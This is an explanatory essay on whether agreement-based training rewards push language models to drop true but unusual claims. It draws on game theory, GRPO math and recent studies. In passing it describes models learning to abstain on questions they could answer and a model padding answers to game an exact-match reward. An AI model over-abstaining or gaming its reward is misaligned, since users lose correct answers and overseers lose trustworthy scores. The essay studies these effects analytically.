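# Do consensus-based rewards teach models to suppress true but unusual information?

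## How agreement with people becomes a training reward

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. This produces the base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. They then shape its answers, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

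For some tasks, the grader can test the result directly, for example by running a program the model wrote. Most questions can't be tested this way, so the reward instead measures agreement with a human-written text, an answer key, people's preferences, or the model's other answers to the same question. A reward based on agreement rather than a direct check of truth is a *consensus-based reward*.

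Agreement and truth usually coincide, except when a model states something correct that the graders did not write down or did not know. Such a statement is an *unlisted true claim*. The concern is that training on agreement teaches models to drop such claims and keep to safe, conventional ones. *Suppression* means that training makes a model less likely to state something true that it could state.

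### Four kinds of agreement

When a model is trained to caption photographs, the reward can be the similarity between its caption and captions that people wrote for the same picture. A text or answer written in advance for this kind of comparison is called a *reference*. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues note in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) that captioning researchers widely use a similarity score called CIDEr as the reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward for general chatbot requests. BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. This worked better than such a crude measure would suggest. Across four benchmarks, one of their models averaged 44.6 after this training, compared with 34.3 before it and 45.9 with a reward learned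 from human preferences.

One way to reward a model is to compare its output with an answer key. Exact match, the strictest version, gives 1 if the output matches the key, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Many questions in medicine or science have no one-line answer, so developers use a rubric, which is a checklist, and another language model checks the answer against each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the combined weight of the desirable items the answer contains and the undesirable items it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items. Rubric items can come from a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the prompt for writing the items describes that answer as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive".

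Someone who asks a chatbot how to sleep better may get two replies and click on the one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers use a large set of these comparisons to train a second language model, the reward model, to score any reply, and that score becomes the reward. The reward model can learn whatever influenced the raters, which may include typicality bias, a preference for familiar text among equally correct answers.

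Finally, a model can be rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each question, provisionally treated the most common one as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it and 0 to the rest. No person labels the answers, so any human agreement in the reward comes from the text and examples the model was trained on earlier. The method raised a mathematics model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

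### How a score changes a model

Training starts from several attempts at one question. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model writes a group of answers (64 per question in the original experiments) and the grader scores each of them. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

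advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and an answer with a negative one becomes less likely.

So there is no fixed pass mark, and a good answer gets a negative advantage if the others in its group score slightly higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however many of the answers were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. In a group of two, any difference in reward, whether 0.5 or 0.001, produces advantages of +1 and −1. Some later versions of the method leave out the division.

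Pure pursuit of a score can wreck a model. Lambert lists the symptoms, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual remedy is a penalty for drift. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was when reinforcement learning began, most often a version that has already learned to follow instructions, and they subtract from the reward a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy. The best possible solution to this combined problem has a simple form. For each answer,

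new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where "base" means the frozen copy and the sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to one. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recalls in a short history of the result.

Under the formula, an answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward. Any other answer keeps some probability, though it can become very rare. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other that they had before training.

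Real training runs stop short of this optimum, and many runs on reasoning tasks now switch off the drift penalty, according to Lambert. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to the exact end point. Without a penalty, the pressure is if anything stronger, because as β shrinks towards zero, even a tiny difference in reward eventually moves all the probability to the highest-scoring answers.

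### One extra fact

The RLHF Book prints two replies to a question about sleeping better. The plain one recommends a regular bedtime (fact A), no caffeine late in the day (fact B), and a quiet, dark bedroom (fact C). The longer one adds, among other things, the value of morning light (fact D). Suppose the plain reply is the reference. Fact D is true, but the reference lacks it. One sampled answer gives A, B and C, and another gives all four.

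Recall is the share of the reference's facts that the answer contains. Both answers contain all three, so both score 1. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the reference contains. This is 3/3 for the short answer and 3/4 for the long one. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 1 for the short answer and 0.857 for the long one. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines these scores over single words and *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) computes them over whole answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

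If F1 is the reward and the group contains only these two answers, the average reward is 0.929. The long answer scores below this average, so training makes it less likely, even though everything in it is true.

A grader that treats D as a mistake does more damage. Suppose a rubric has lines for A, B and C, each with weight 1, and a line with weight −1 for making a false statement. If the grader wrongly marks D as false, the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues gives the long answer a score of 0.75. A heavier penalty would lower the score further.

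| Grader | Reward for A, B, C | Reward for A, B, C, D | Odds of the long answer against the short one, at the optimum with β = 0.1 | Treatment of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | unchanged | ignored |
| F1 | 1 | 0.857 | about 4 times lower | diluted |
| Rubric whose grader takes D for an error | 1 | 0.75 | about 12 times lower | penalized |

A true claim that is not on the list may thus be ignored, diluted or penalized, and only the last two discourage a model from making it. In the rubric data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every line had a positive weight, so adding a claim from outside the list, true or false, did not directly lower the model's reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs its judge to lower a general score for support when a response makes unsupported claims, even ones outside the rubric. Fact D is therefore at risk if that judge cannot find evidence for it. The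 clearest case is in computer vision, where Pinto and colleagues trained a model to mark out the objects in an image with a reward that subtracts 0.3 for every predicted object that matches nothing in the human annotations. The penalty is the same whether the model invented the object or the annotators skipped a real one.

Precision is there to discourage padding and guesswork, so designers can't simply remove it. In early trials for *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to answer questions using a search tool, an exact-match reward often led the model to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. The project switched to F1 to stop this. But precision also penalizes fact D, because a grader that checks answers only against the reference can't distinguish it from padding.

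Whether the reward discourages D also depends on the other answers in the group, which the table doesn't show. Adding a third answer that gives only A, with a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5, lowers the group average to 0.786. The answer with D is then above average, so training makes it more likely, though by less than the answer without D. An F1 reward can therefore raise the number of answers that mention D while the model is still weak. It pushes directly against D only once most of the competing answers are complete, which suggests that short training runs could miss this effect.

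When the whole answer is a single item, an answer missing from the key gets the low score even if it is valid. Zhang and colleagues found that 27.6 percent of the training questions in MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take several steps to answer, have more than one valid answer although the key lists only one. They write that rewarding only the listed answer will "implicitly penalize" the others. Majority voting can also penalize correct answers, because it rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose that 40 of 64 sampled answers to a sum are 12 and the other 24 are 14, and that 14 is right. The average reward is 0.625, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each right one gets about −1.29. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding every answer outside the majority, which on hard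 questions may well include the correct one. Drawing more samples helps if the vote went wrong by chance, but not if the model's most probable answer is wrong. This distinction is central to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Silence, ignorance and denial

If a trained model does not mention morning light, at least four different things may have happened, and people often run them together.

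The model may never have learned the fact, in which case no reward can have suppressed it and the remedy is better data. A second possibility is that the model has learned the fact but omits it. For example, it leaves out morning light when asked for advice on sleep, but answers yes when asked directly whether morning light helps. The model may have done this before any reward training, so the omission alone is little evidence that the reward caused it. A third possibility is that the model mentions the fact less often than it did before reward training, as the formula predicts under dilution or penalty. Detecting this requires sampling many answers before and after training. A fourth possibility is that the model answers that the fact is false when asked about it.

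A fact's absence from a reference doesn't by itself teach a model to deny that fact. An answer that gives A, B and C and then adds that morning light makes no difference also has a precision of 3/4, so F1 penalises the denial as much as the fact. The answer would score higher if it didn't mention morning light at all. To teach denial, a grader has to give a higher score to the false statement, for example because the key is wrong or because the raters believe the statement.

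Some evidence also suggests that a model may retain a fact it no longer includes in its answers. Lambert reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning disturbed earlier skills less than training on demonstrations did, and in which models forgot more the further they drifted from their starting point. This evidence is indirect because the experiments measured performance on earlier tasks, not whether models retained individual uncommon facts.

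### Unusual wording and unusual content

A correct answer can also get a low score when its content is ordinary and matches the key but its wording is unusual. *RecMem* (2026) observes that word-level F1 is close to 0 when the key has "16 March, 2023" and the model writes a sentence that ends in "2023-03-16". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares strings and may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2".

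The effect on measured scores can be large. In one run in *SanSi* (2026), training about doubled the length of a model's short answers. Exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6 and F1 from 39.5 to 29.1, but a grader that judged meaning found about as many answers correct as before, 37.5 percent against 37.0. Judged only by exact match and F1, the model would have seemed to have lost much of its knowledge.

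A grader that understands paraphrase can handle differences in wording, but D still has no entry to match because it is not a paraphrase of A, B or C. Evidence that string matching rejects correct answers is therefore not yet evidence that agreement suppresses unusual truths. Some cases are hard to classify as differences in wording or content. One of the longer answers in *SanSi* was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the key had "Dr. Socrates". The year could be treated as a difference in form, but it is also a small extra fact. Including it lowers exact match from 1 to 0 and word-level F1 from 1 to 0.8.

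There are three competing views on the practical effect of rewarding agreement. The first is that such a reward credits only what a model and its graders both know, so a model scores best by leaving out everything else. Defenders of this view draw on the theory of games that reward players for matching one another's reports. The second is that most statements that depart from a good reference are wrong, so rewarding agreement removes far more error than truth. The third is that the fault lies in particular scoring rules, and that a better rule can reward agreement without favouring whatever the majority says.

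## The view that agreement pays only for shared knowledge

The ESP game, which appeared online in the early 2000s, rewarded people for agreeing with a stranger. Two players who could not communicate saw the same picture and typed words for it, and the first word both typed became the picture's label. Von Ahn and Dabbish explained in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* that the labels would help search engines find images and help websites describe them to visually impaired people. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played and had produced more than 50 million labels, according to Jain and Parkes (2013) in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*.

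Suppose the picture shows a woodcock, a brown bird with a long bill, and one player recognizes the species. The other player, a stranger, may not, so "woodcock" is risky and "bird" is nearly safe. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, built a theory around this example. It covers any scheme in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are, whatever measure of closeness the designer picks. In one of their examples, which works much like a text-similarity reward, two people transcribe the same thirty seconds of speech and lose money for each edit needed to make the transcripts match.

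### A game with four animals

The model begins with a list of possible *states of the world*. Let the picture show a woodcock, a sparrow, a dog or a cat, which makes four states, and let both players know in advance how likely each one is. A player's *partition* sorts the states into groups that the player can tell apart. Someone who looks at the picture learns which group the true state belongs to and nothing finer. Ann can tell all four animals apart, while Ben can only tell birds from mammals:

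- Ann: {woodcock}, {sparrow}, {dog}, {cat}
- Ben: {woodcock, sparrow}, {dog, cat}

Merging groups makes a partition coarser, and the *common-knowledge partition* is the finest one that you can reach this way from each player's partition. Here it is the same as Ben's, because each of Ann's groups fits inside one of his. So when a woodcock appears, "this is a bird" is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Only Ann knows that the bird is a woodcock.

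Common knowledge can be less than what both players know. Suppose the photographs are blurry. Ben confuses the woodcock with the sparrow and the dog with the cat, while Ann confuses only the sparrow with the dog. If the picture shows a woodcock, both players know that it shows a bird. But Ben can't rule out a sparrow, and if it were a sparrow, Ann would not know that it was a bird. Together, their confusions link all four animals, so the only partition coarser than both players' partitions puts the animals in one group. The players therefore have no common knowledge about which of the four the picture shows.

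In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is strict if changing alone always lowers that player's reward. Waggoner and Chen prove that any agreement scheme whose reward falls as the answers move apart has a strict equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge only. Both players have the same common knowledge, so they give the same answer, and a player who changes answer alone breaks the match and earns less. Suppose a match earns each player one point and anything else earns none. If Ann and Ben both type "bird", they earn a point each. If Ann alone switches to "woodcock", which is true and more informative, she earns nothing.

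Another equilibrium is for both players to type "dog" whatever the picture shows, since neither gains by stopping alone. Reasoning about the partner can also lead players to worse answers than their common knowledge alone would support. In another of Waggoner and Chen's examples, the answer to a question is star in state 1 and triangle in states 2 and 3, and the states have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Ann can't tell state 2 from state 3, and Ben can't tell state 1 from state 2. Suppose Ben gives the answer he thinks is more likely to be right. In state 2 he says star, because he finds state 1 slightly more likely. When Ann learns that the state is 2 or 3, she is certain the answer is triangle, but there is a 58 percent chance (0.35 out of 0.60) that the state is 2 and Ben will say star. So Ann says star in every state, and Ben's best reply is to do the same. In state 3, they both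 say star even though each knows the answer is triangle.

### What no payment rule can do

Waggoner and Chen's second main result is that when nobody verifies the answers, no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium in which the answers are more specific than common knowledge. The exception is when the designer restricts what information the players may have.

Ann and Ben's case shows why. A woodcock and a sparrow look the same to Ben, so he answers both pictures in the same way. The payment depends only on the two players' reports, so whichever report earns Ann the most when the picture is a woodcock also earns her the most when it is a sparrow. No rule can make "woodcock" her single best answer to one picture and "sparrow" her single best answer to the other. The published proof uses a partner who knows nothing, but the reasoning is the same. Some later schemes avoid this problem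 by adding assumptions about the players' information, and the third view starts from those schemes.

The theorem concerns only strict incentives. A rule that paid Ann a flat fee for any answer would give her no financial reason to type "woodcock", but no reason to avoid it either. So a designer who can't check the answers can't selectively reward Ann's extra knowledge, but doesn't have to punish it, as paying for agreement does. Recall and F1 differed in the same way over fact D, the advice about morning light.

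### The odds of a match

Real partners are less predictable than Ben. Suppose that for pictures of woodcocks the partner types "bird" 80 percent of the time and "woodcock" 20 percent of the time. With one point per match, "bird" earns 0.8 points on average and "woodcock" earns 0.2, even though both are true and "woodcock" is more informative. A match on "woodcock" would have to be worth more than four times as many points as a match on "bird" to earn more on average.

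Google ran a version of the ESP game that gave more points for more specific labels, from 50 to 150. At these odds, players would still do better with "bird". Even if "bird" scored the minimum and "woodcock" the maximum, "bird" would average 0.8 × 50 = 40 points and "woodcock" 0.2 × 150 = 30.

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, studied what people typed in Google's version of the game. They point out that a player who recognizes an oak has no reason to type "oak", because "tree", "leaves" and "green" are all more likely to match. Of the images labeled "guy", 81 percent were also labeled "man". They then wrote a program that played with people without looking at the picture. It guessed the next word from the "off-limits" words, which were labels that earlier players had agreed on and that no longer counted. The program matched its human partner on 69 percent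 of all images, and on 81 percent of those with at least one off-limits word. The game lost detail, but they add that none of the labels were wrong.

Players had rarer words available. Robertson and colleagues scored each word by how hard it was to predict, in bits, where one more bit means half the probability. The average rose from 8.7 bits for the first word a player typed to 11.7 bits for the fifth and later words, making the later words about eight times less predictable. This fits the idea that players held specific words back, but obvious words also come to mind first even when they earn no reward. The study had no group playing under a different scoring system, so it can't separate the two explanations.

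Jain and Parkes compared scoring systems using a theoretical model in which each player chooses an effort level and the order in which to type words. Low effort yields only the most common words for the picture, while high effort draws on all the words for it. If every match scores the same and players want to match quickly, low effort with the most common words first is an equilibrium. It is even the best reply to a partner who makes high effort but also types common words first. If players would rather match on rare words, typing the most common words first becomes a losing strategy, and typing the rarest first becomes an equilibrium. Scoring can therefore reverse the order in which players offer words, but this only helps with words both players know, because a word scores only if both type it.

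### Copying someone who knows less

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model to reproduce written examples called demonstrations, can also leave a model's extra knowledge unused, even though it involves no partner and no reward.

Training on demonstrations raises the probability of whatever the demonstrators wrote, and a perfect imitator gives each answer the same probability that a demonstrator would. If demonstrators label woodcocks "bird" 80 percent of the time and "woodcock" 20 percent of the time, the imitator does the same, however certain it is of the species. Its knowledge of birds is useful in training only where it helps predict what a demonstrator would write. If the people in the training data use a calculator to multiply two-digit numbers, a model that can do the multiplication unaided learns to use one just as often. It may also learn to ask for information that it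 already has.

The opposite mismatch is usually more dangerous. When a demonstrator confidently writes down facts the model hasn't learned, the model learns to sound just as confident while guessing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk in 2023 mainly about this problem. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported one of his examples, in which a training set pairs a question about the title of the *Star Wars* film about Han Solo with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model never learned that fact, the example teaches it to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer.

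The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retold Schulman's argument and applied it to models trained on ChatGPT's output. Such a model will learn to invent facts when it is trained on ChatGPT answers that go beyond its own knowledge. Goldberg adds that the model also "may learn to abstain" on questions it could have answered, if ChatGPT could not answer them and the training examples contain "I don't know" instead.

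Readers raised several objections in the comments under Goldberg's post. One pointed to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the model trained on demonstrations made things up less often than both the base model and the models that went on to reinforcement learning. Another replied that the figure pools models of different sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest. A third reader objected that Schulman's argument depends on the assumption that fine-tuning changes only the last layers of the network. If it changes all of them, the model can store the new fact, much as it does during its original training. Someone else asked why training on a true answer should teach a model to lie. A later commenter answered that teaching a model the populations of some countries doesn't teach it the populations of the others, so it gets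 into the habit of answering without knowing the answer.

These objections are all about invented facts. They don't affect the claim about abstaining, since in that case the model already has the fact and doesn't need to store anything new.

Experimental evidence is lopsided in the same way. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned a small model on several versions of the same training set. All versions had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and they differed in whether the facts in the remaining answers were ones that the base model could reliably recall. When all of them were, 51.8 percent of the claims in the model's biographies of real people held up, against 39.1 percent when none were. That supports Schulman on invention. (The answers with unfamiliar facts also contained fewer claims, which the experiment did not control for.)

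The model trained on familiar facts declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the model trained on unfamiliar facts. It also made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 3,680. So the training that reduced false claims also reduced true ones. But no version of the training set contained answers that deliberately said less than the model knew, which is the case Goldberg's remark is about.

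*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer. On questions that had an answer, the models it tested chose "Unknown" 34.5 percent of the time when the prompt offered that option. This tendency grew most in a version fresh from supervised fine-tuning and hardly at all in one trained by reinforcement learning alone. False abstentions rose with capability, so missing knowledge does not easily explain them. The paper's explanation is that the training examples teach a broad rule that "Unknown" is often acceptable when a question takes some thought. This is knowledge withheld because of training on demonstrations, but it comes from an overgeneral habit that could form even if the demonstrators knew at least as much as the model.

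### From a partner to a fixed grader

Goldberg's remedy for both mismatches is reinforcement learning, with low scores for made-up answers. For the scoring, Goldberg suggests a second language model that compares each answer with one written by a person. It could check, for example, whether one text contains facts that the other lacks. The remedy for copying is therefore also a consensus-based reward, and such a check would flag fact D as well as an invented fact.

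Rewards based on people's approval have a similar weakness, as Schulman said in the same talk. According to The Decoder, he described the feedback behind ChatGPT as measuring "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a new idea may sound wrong at first.

A theory about two players may not apply here. Ben adjusts to Ann, but a reference written last year is fixed, so there is no chain of guesses about guesses and no obvious role for common knowledge.

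Rewarding agreement still gives a model an incentive to withhold information that others lack. In an appendix, Waggoner and Chen show that when a fully informed player has a less informed partner, the informed player's best response is to mimic the partner exactly. This step doesn't require the partner to respond, so the same reasoning applies to a model scored against a reference. If the model earns 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise, its expected reward for an answer is the probability that the answer matches. It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be the reference, even when it knows something more precise.

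Mixing the two answers also lowers the reward. A model that says "bird" 80 percent of the time and "woodcock" 20 percent of the time, as the references do, earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while one that always says "bird" earns 0.8. A reward for agreement therefore favors the common answer more strongly than imitation does, since maximizing it eliminates the "woodcock" answers that the perfect imitator kept at 20 percent. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum divides the odds of "woodcock" against "bird" by exp(0.6/0.1), or about 400. This happens whether or not the model reasons about the grader, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

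A fixed grader changes how much knowledge the reward can cover. An ornithologist who writes references gains nothing by matching the model, and so has no reason to simplify "woodcock" to "bird". The model can then be rewarded for "woodcock", even if hardly anyone else knows the word. The reward can cover only what the grader wrote down, but that may be a good deal more than an ESP player would have risked.

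A fixed written reference also prevents the drift that can occur when two players adapt to each other. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies graders who form a fine-grained impression of an essay but can only report "high" or "low", and who earn a point for agreeing. Suppose graders are told to say "high" for any essay above 0.1, where the average essay is 0. A grader whose impression is 0.11 estimates only a 48 percent chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1, and so says "low". As such graders switch, the effective cutoff rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16, until everyone says "low" about every essay. The closest parallel in training is the majority-vote reward, whose target moves as the model changes.

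This leaves open how strong the pressure is in practice, and whether graders accept an answer more specific than their own. An experiment in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) bears on both questions. The researchers asked a model that reads images to name flowers, dishes and pets. Before any further training, it gave the specific name 38.1 percent of the time and a correct but generic one, such as "dog" for a samoyed, 39.4 percent of the time. When the researchers took the best of 64 attempts at each picture, the share of specific names rose to 63.4 percent, though this overstates what the model knows because 64 attempts leave room for lucky guesses.

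They then trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs whose reference answers named the species. When only answers at least as specific as the reference earned a reward, specific names on the flowers, dishes and pets rose to 52.2 percent and generic ones fell to 16.2 percent, but wrong answers rose from 15.4 to 21.5 percent. In another run, a generic answer earned half a point and a nearly specific one earned three quarters. Under that scoring, a specific guess earns more on average than a safe generic answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Specific names reached 61.1 percent in that run, and wrong answers fell to 12.6 percent.

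Training the model to agree with specific references made it more specific, whereas people in the ESP game became less specific. The model already favored generic words before this training, and Angheben and colleagues suspect that this habit came from the original training text, where such words are far more common. None of the runs used generic references, so the experiment did not measure how often a model trained on "bird" would still name a woodcock.

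The language model that graded the answers also gave full marks to those more specific than the reference. In the woodcock example, this leniency would reverse the incentive. Suppose the reference is still "bird" 80 percent of the time, and "bird" gets half a point when the reference is "woodcock". Then "woodcock" always scores 1, and "bird" scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average.

However, that grader was given only the two labels, not the photograph. With "bird" as the reference, it would have to treat "woodcock" and "sparrow" alike, just as Ben does. A model that called the woodcock a sparrow would therefore get a full point 80 percent of the time, and its average of 0.8 would be close to the 0.9 for "bird". The correct species would score higher than the wrong one only against the 20 percent of references that name the species.

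## The view that agreement mostly filters out error

A grader who can't tell a woodcock from a sparrow may still know how often models get species names wrong. If most of the names are guesses, a reward that encourages the model to say "bird" instead removes more wrong answers than right ones. The argument for consensus-based rewards is that the same holds for unusual claims of every kind.

### How many unusual claims are true

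Give each true claim a value of +1 and each false one a value of −1. If 20 percent of a model's unusual claims are true, their average value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Discouraging all of them then improves the model's answers, even though some truths go too. If 70 percent are true, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the same penalty does harm. (These percentages are only illustrations.)

The break-even point here is 50 percent, but it depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, unusual claims have to be true at least 75 percent of the time to be worth having. The developer of a medical chatbot could therefore reasonably discourage unusual claims even when they are more likely true than false.

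All this concerns averages, but a model may be sure of one unusual claim and be guessing at four others. Ideally it would drop only the guesses, but a grader that has only a reference deducts the same amount for each claim. The average can also change while the reference stays the same, because more of a model's unusual claims are true as it improves. A penalty that used to help can then start to do harm.

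Figures in *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough estimate of the real percentage in one setting, a small mathematics model trained on competition problems with a majority-vote reward. Late in training, 94.2 percent of the rewards were correct. Of the mistaken rewards, 82 percent were false positives, wrong answers that got a 1. The other 18 percent were false negatives, correct answers that got a 0, and they made up about 1 percent of all answers. Since about 70 percent of the model's answers were correct by then, roughly one in 25 answers outside the majority was right, which gives those answers an average value of about −0.92 on the scale above.

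Individual questions can depart from the overall pattern. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 sampled answers agree on a wrong result, 10 are correct, and 4 are wrong in other ways. The 14 answers outside the majority get no reward, but their average value is about +0.43 if a correct answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Discouraging unusual answers can therefore help across a whole set of problems but be a mistake on the hard ones.

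### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that explains why agreement can be evidence of truth. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such voters, this rises to 92.2 percent. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time and a majority of eleven only 24.7 percent.

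Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, apply the same threshold to language models: voting helps if each answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right and amplifies the error otherwise. This threshold is too strict for questions with many possible answers. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over five wrong ones. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about 8. The right answer loses only if a single wrong answer gets more votes.

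Independence is the harder condition to meet, and it matters because three voters who always make the same mistakes are no better than one. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly voters' mistakes correlate, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the voters always fail on the same questions). Repeated attempts by one model scored 0.68, models of different sizes from one family scored 0.52, and models from different developers scored 0.47, which is still far from independent.

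On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, voting over 32 attempts by one model gave the right answer 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for a vote among four different models with one attempt each. Some of that gap could come from stronger models in the mixed panel. When Liu matched the accuracy of the voters, the mixed panel was still ahead by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but its lead almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

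Liu also used agreement to train a model. The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems, and Liu trained it to reproduce up to two solutions per problem that matched a target answer. Using the majority answer of three other models as the target produced most of the gain that using the answer key did. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, rose by 4.5 points with the other models' majority answer, 5.5 with the answer key, and 1.5 with its own majority answer.

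The experiment was small, with one run for each target. Two of the three other models were mathematics specialists with 7 billion parameters, so their votes may have helped because they were more accurate, and not only because they came from different models. When the model being trained had 7 billion parameters, outside votes no longer had an advantage. The gains were 8.5 points with the other models' majority, 9.0 with the model's own majority and 10.5 with the answer key. The method also suppresses unusual answers less than reinforcement learning does, because it discards solutions outside the majority without directly making them less likely.

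### Why wrong votes can still teach

Reinforcement learning on a model's own votes often works better than the quality of the votes would suggest. In *WRONG VOTES, RIGHT GRADIENTS*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) used published results to calculate how much each method improved a model as a percentage of the gain from a gold reward, which is computed from answers known to be correct. RESTRAIN, a method that modifies the voting reward, recovered 97 percent of that gain with one model and 81 percent with another. The TTRL results were above 100 percent, but the comparison favors TTRL because it trained on the test questions and the gold-reward method did not.

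To find out why this works, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, twice from the same starting point, once with a gold reward and once with a majority-vote reward. Both runs used the same mathematics problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 answers to each. At the start, the most common answer was right on only about a third of the problems.

Their explanation is that each training step combines answers to many questions. An answer's *gradient* is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. A training step adds up the gradients of all the answers in the batch, weighted by their advantages, and changes the parameters once. Every question shares those parameters, so an update from one question also affects the others.

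In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own answers accounted for 0.09 to 0.38 percent of the change in two Qwen models' replies to it, and for 0.83 percent in a Llama model with a batch of 64. The rest of the change came from the other questions. In the first batch of the main run, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions that had drawn both right and wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update from voting still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those 76. This depends on large batches, since a question's own share was 3 to 30 percent in batches of only 8.

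Wilson and colleagues then regraded the same answers with both rewards, this time using five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They compared the resulting updates by their cosine, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated updates and −1 for opposed ones. Gold rewards on two separate halves of the questions gave updates with a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84, because much of each update is specific to the questions in its half. When voting replaced the gold reward on one half, the range was almost the same, between 0.36 and 0.83.

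They corrected for the differences between the halves with the formula

corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z)

where X compares voting with gold, Y compares gold with gold, and Z compares voting with voting, always across the two halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. Every model came out between 0.997 and 1.013. (Sampling noise can push the estimate slightly above 1.) On average, then, voting changed the model in the same direction as the correct answers did.

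The comparison left out questions on which all the answers got the same gold score, because a gold reward gives no direction on them. These made up 92 of the 256 questions in the main model's first batch, and voting still picks a winner on many of them. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the part of the update that pointed away from the gold direction grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the gold update.

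### Shared and unshared errors

If the mistake on each question has nothing to do with the mistakes on the others, the effects of wrong votes on training mostly cancel out. The useful part of the training signal adds up, because better reasoning helps on many questions at once. Similarly, 100 steps in random directions usually take a person only about 10 steps from the start, while 100 steps in the same direction take them 100 steps away.

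Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρₑ be the average cosine between the errors on different questions, and ρ₉ the same for the gold gradients. If errors and gold gradients are equally large, Wilson and colleagues' result becomes

(misdirection / gold update)² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉)

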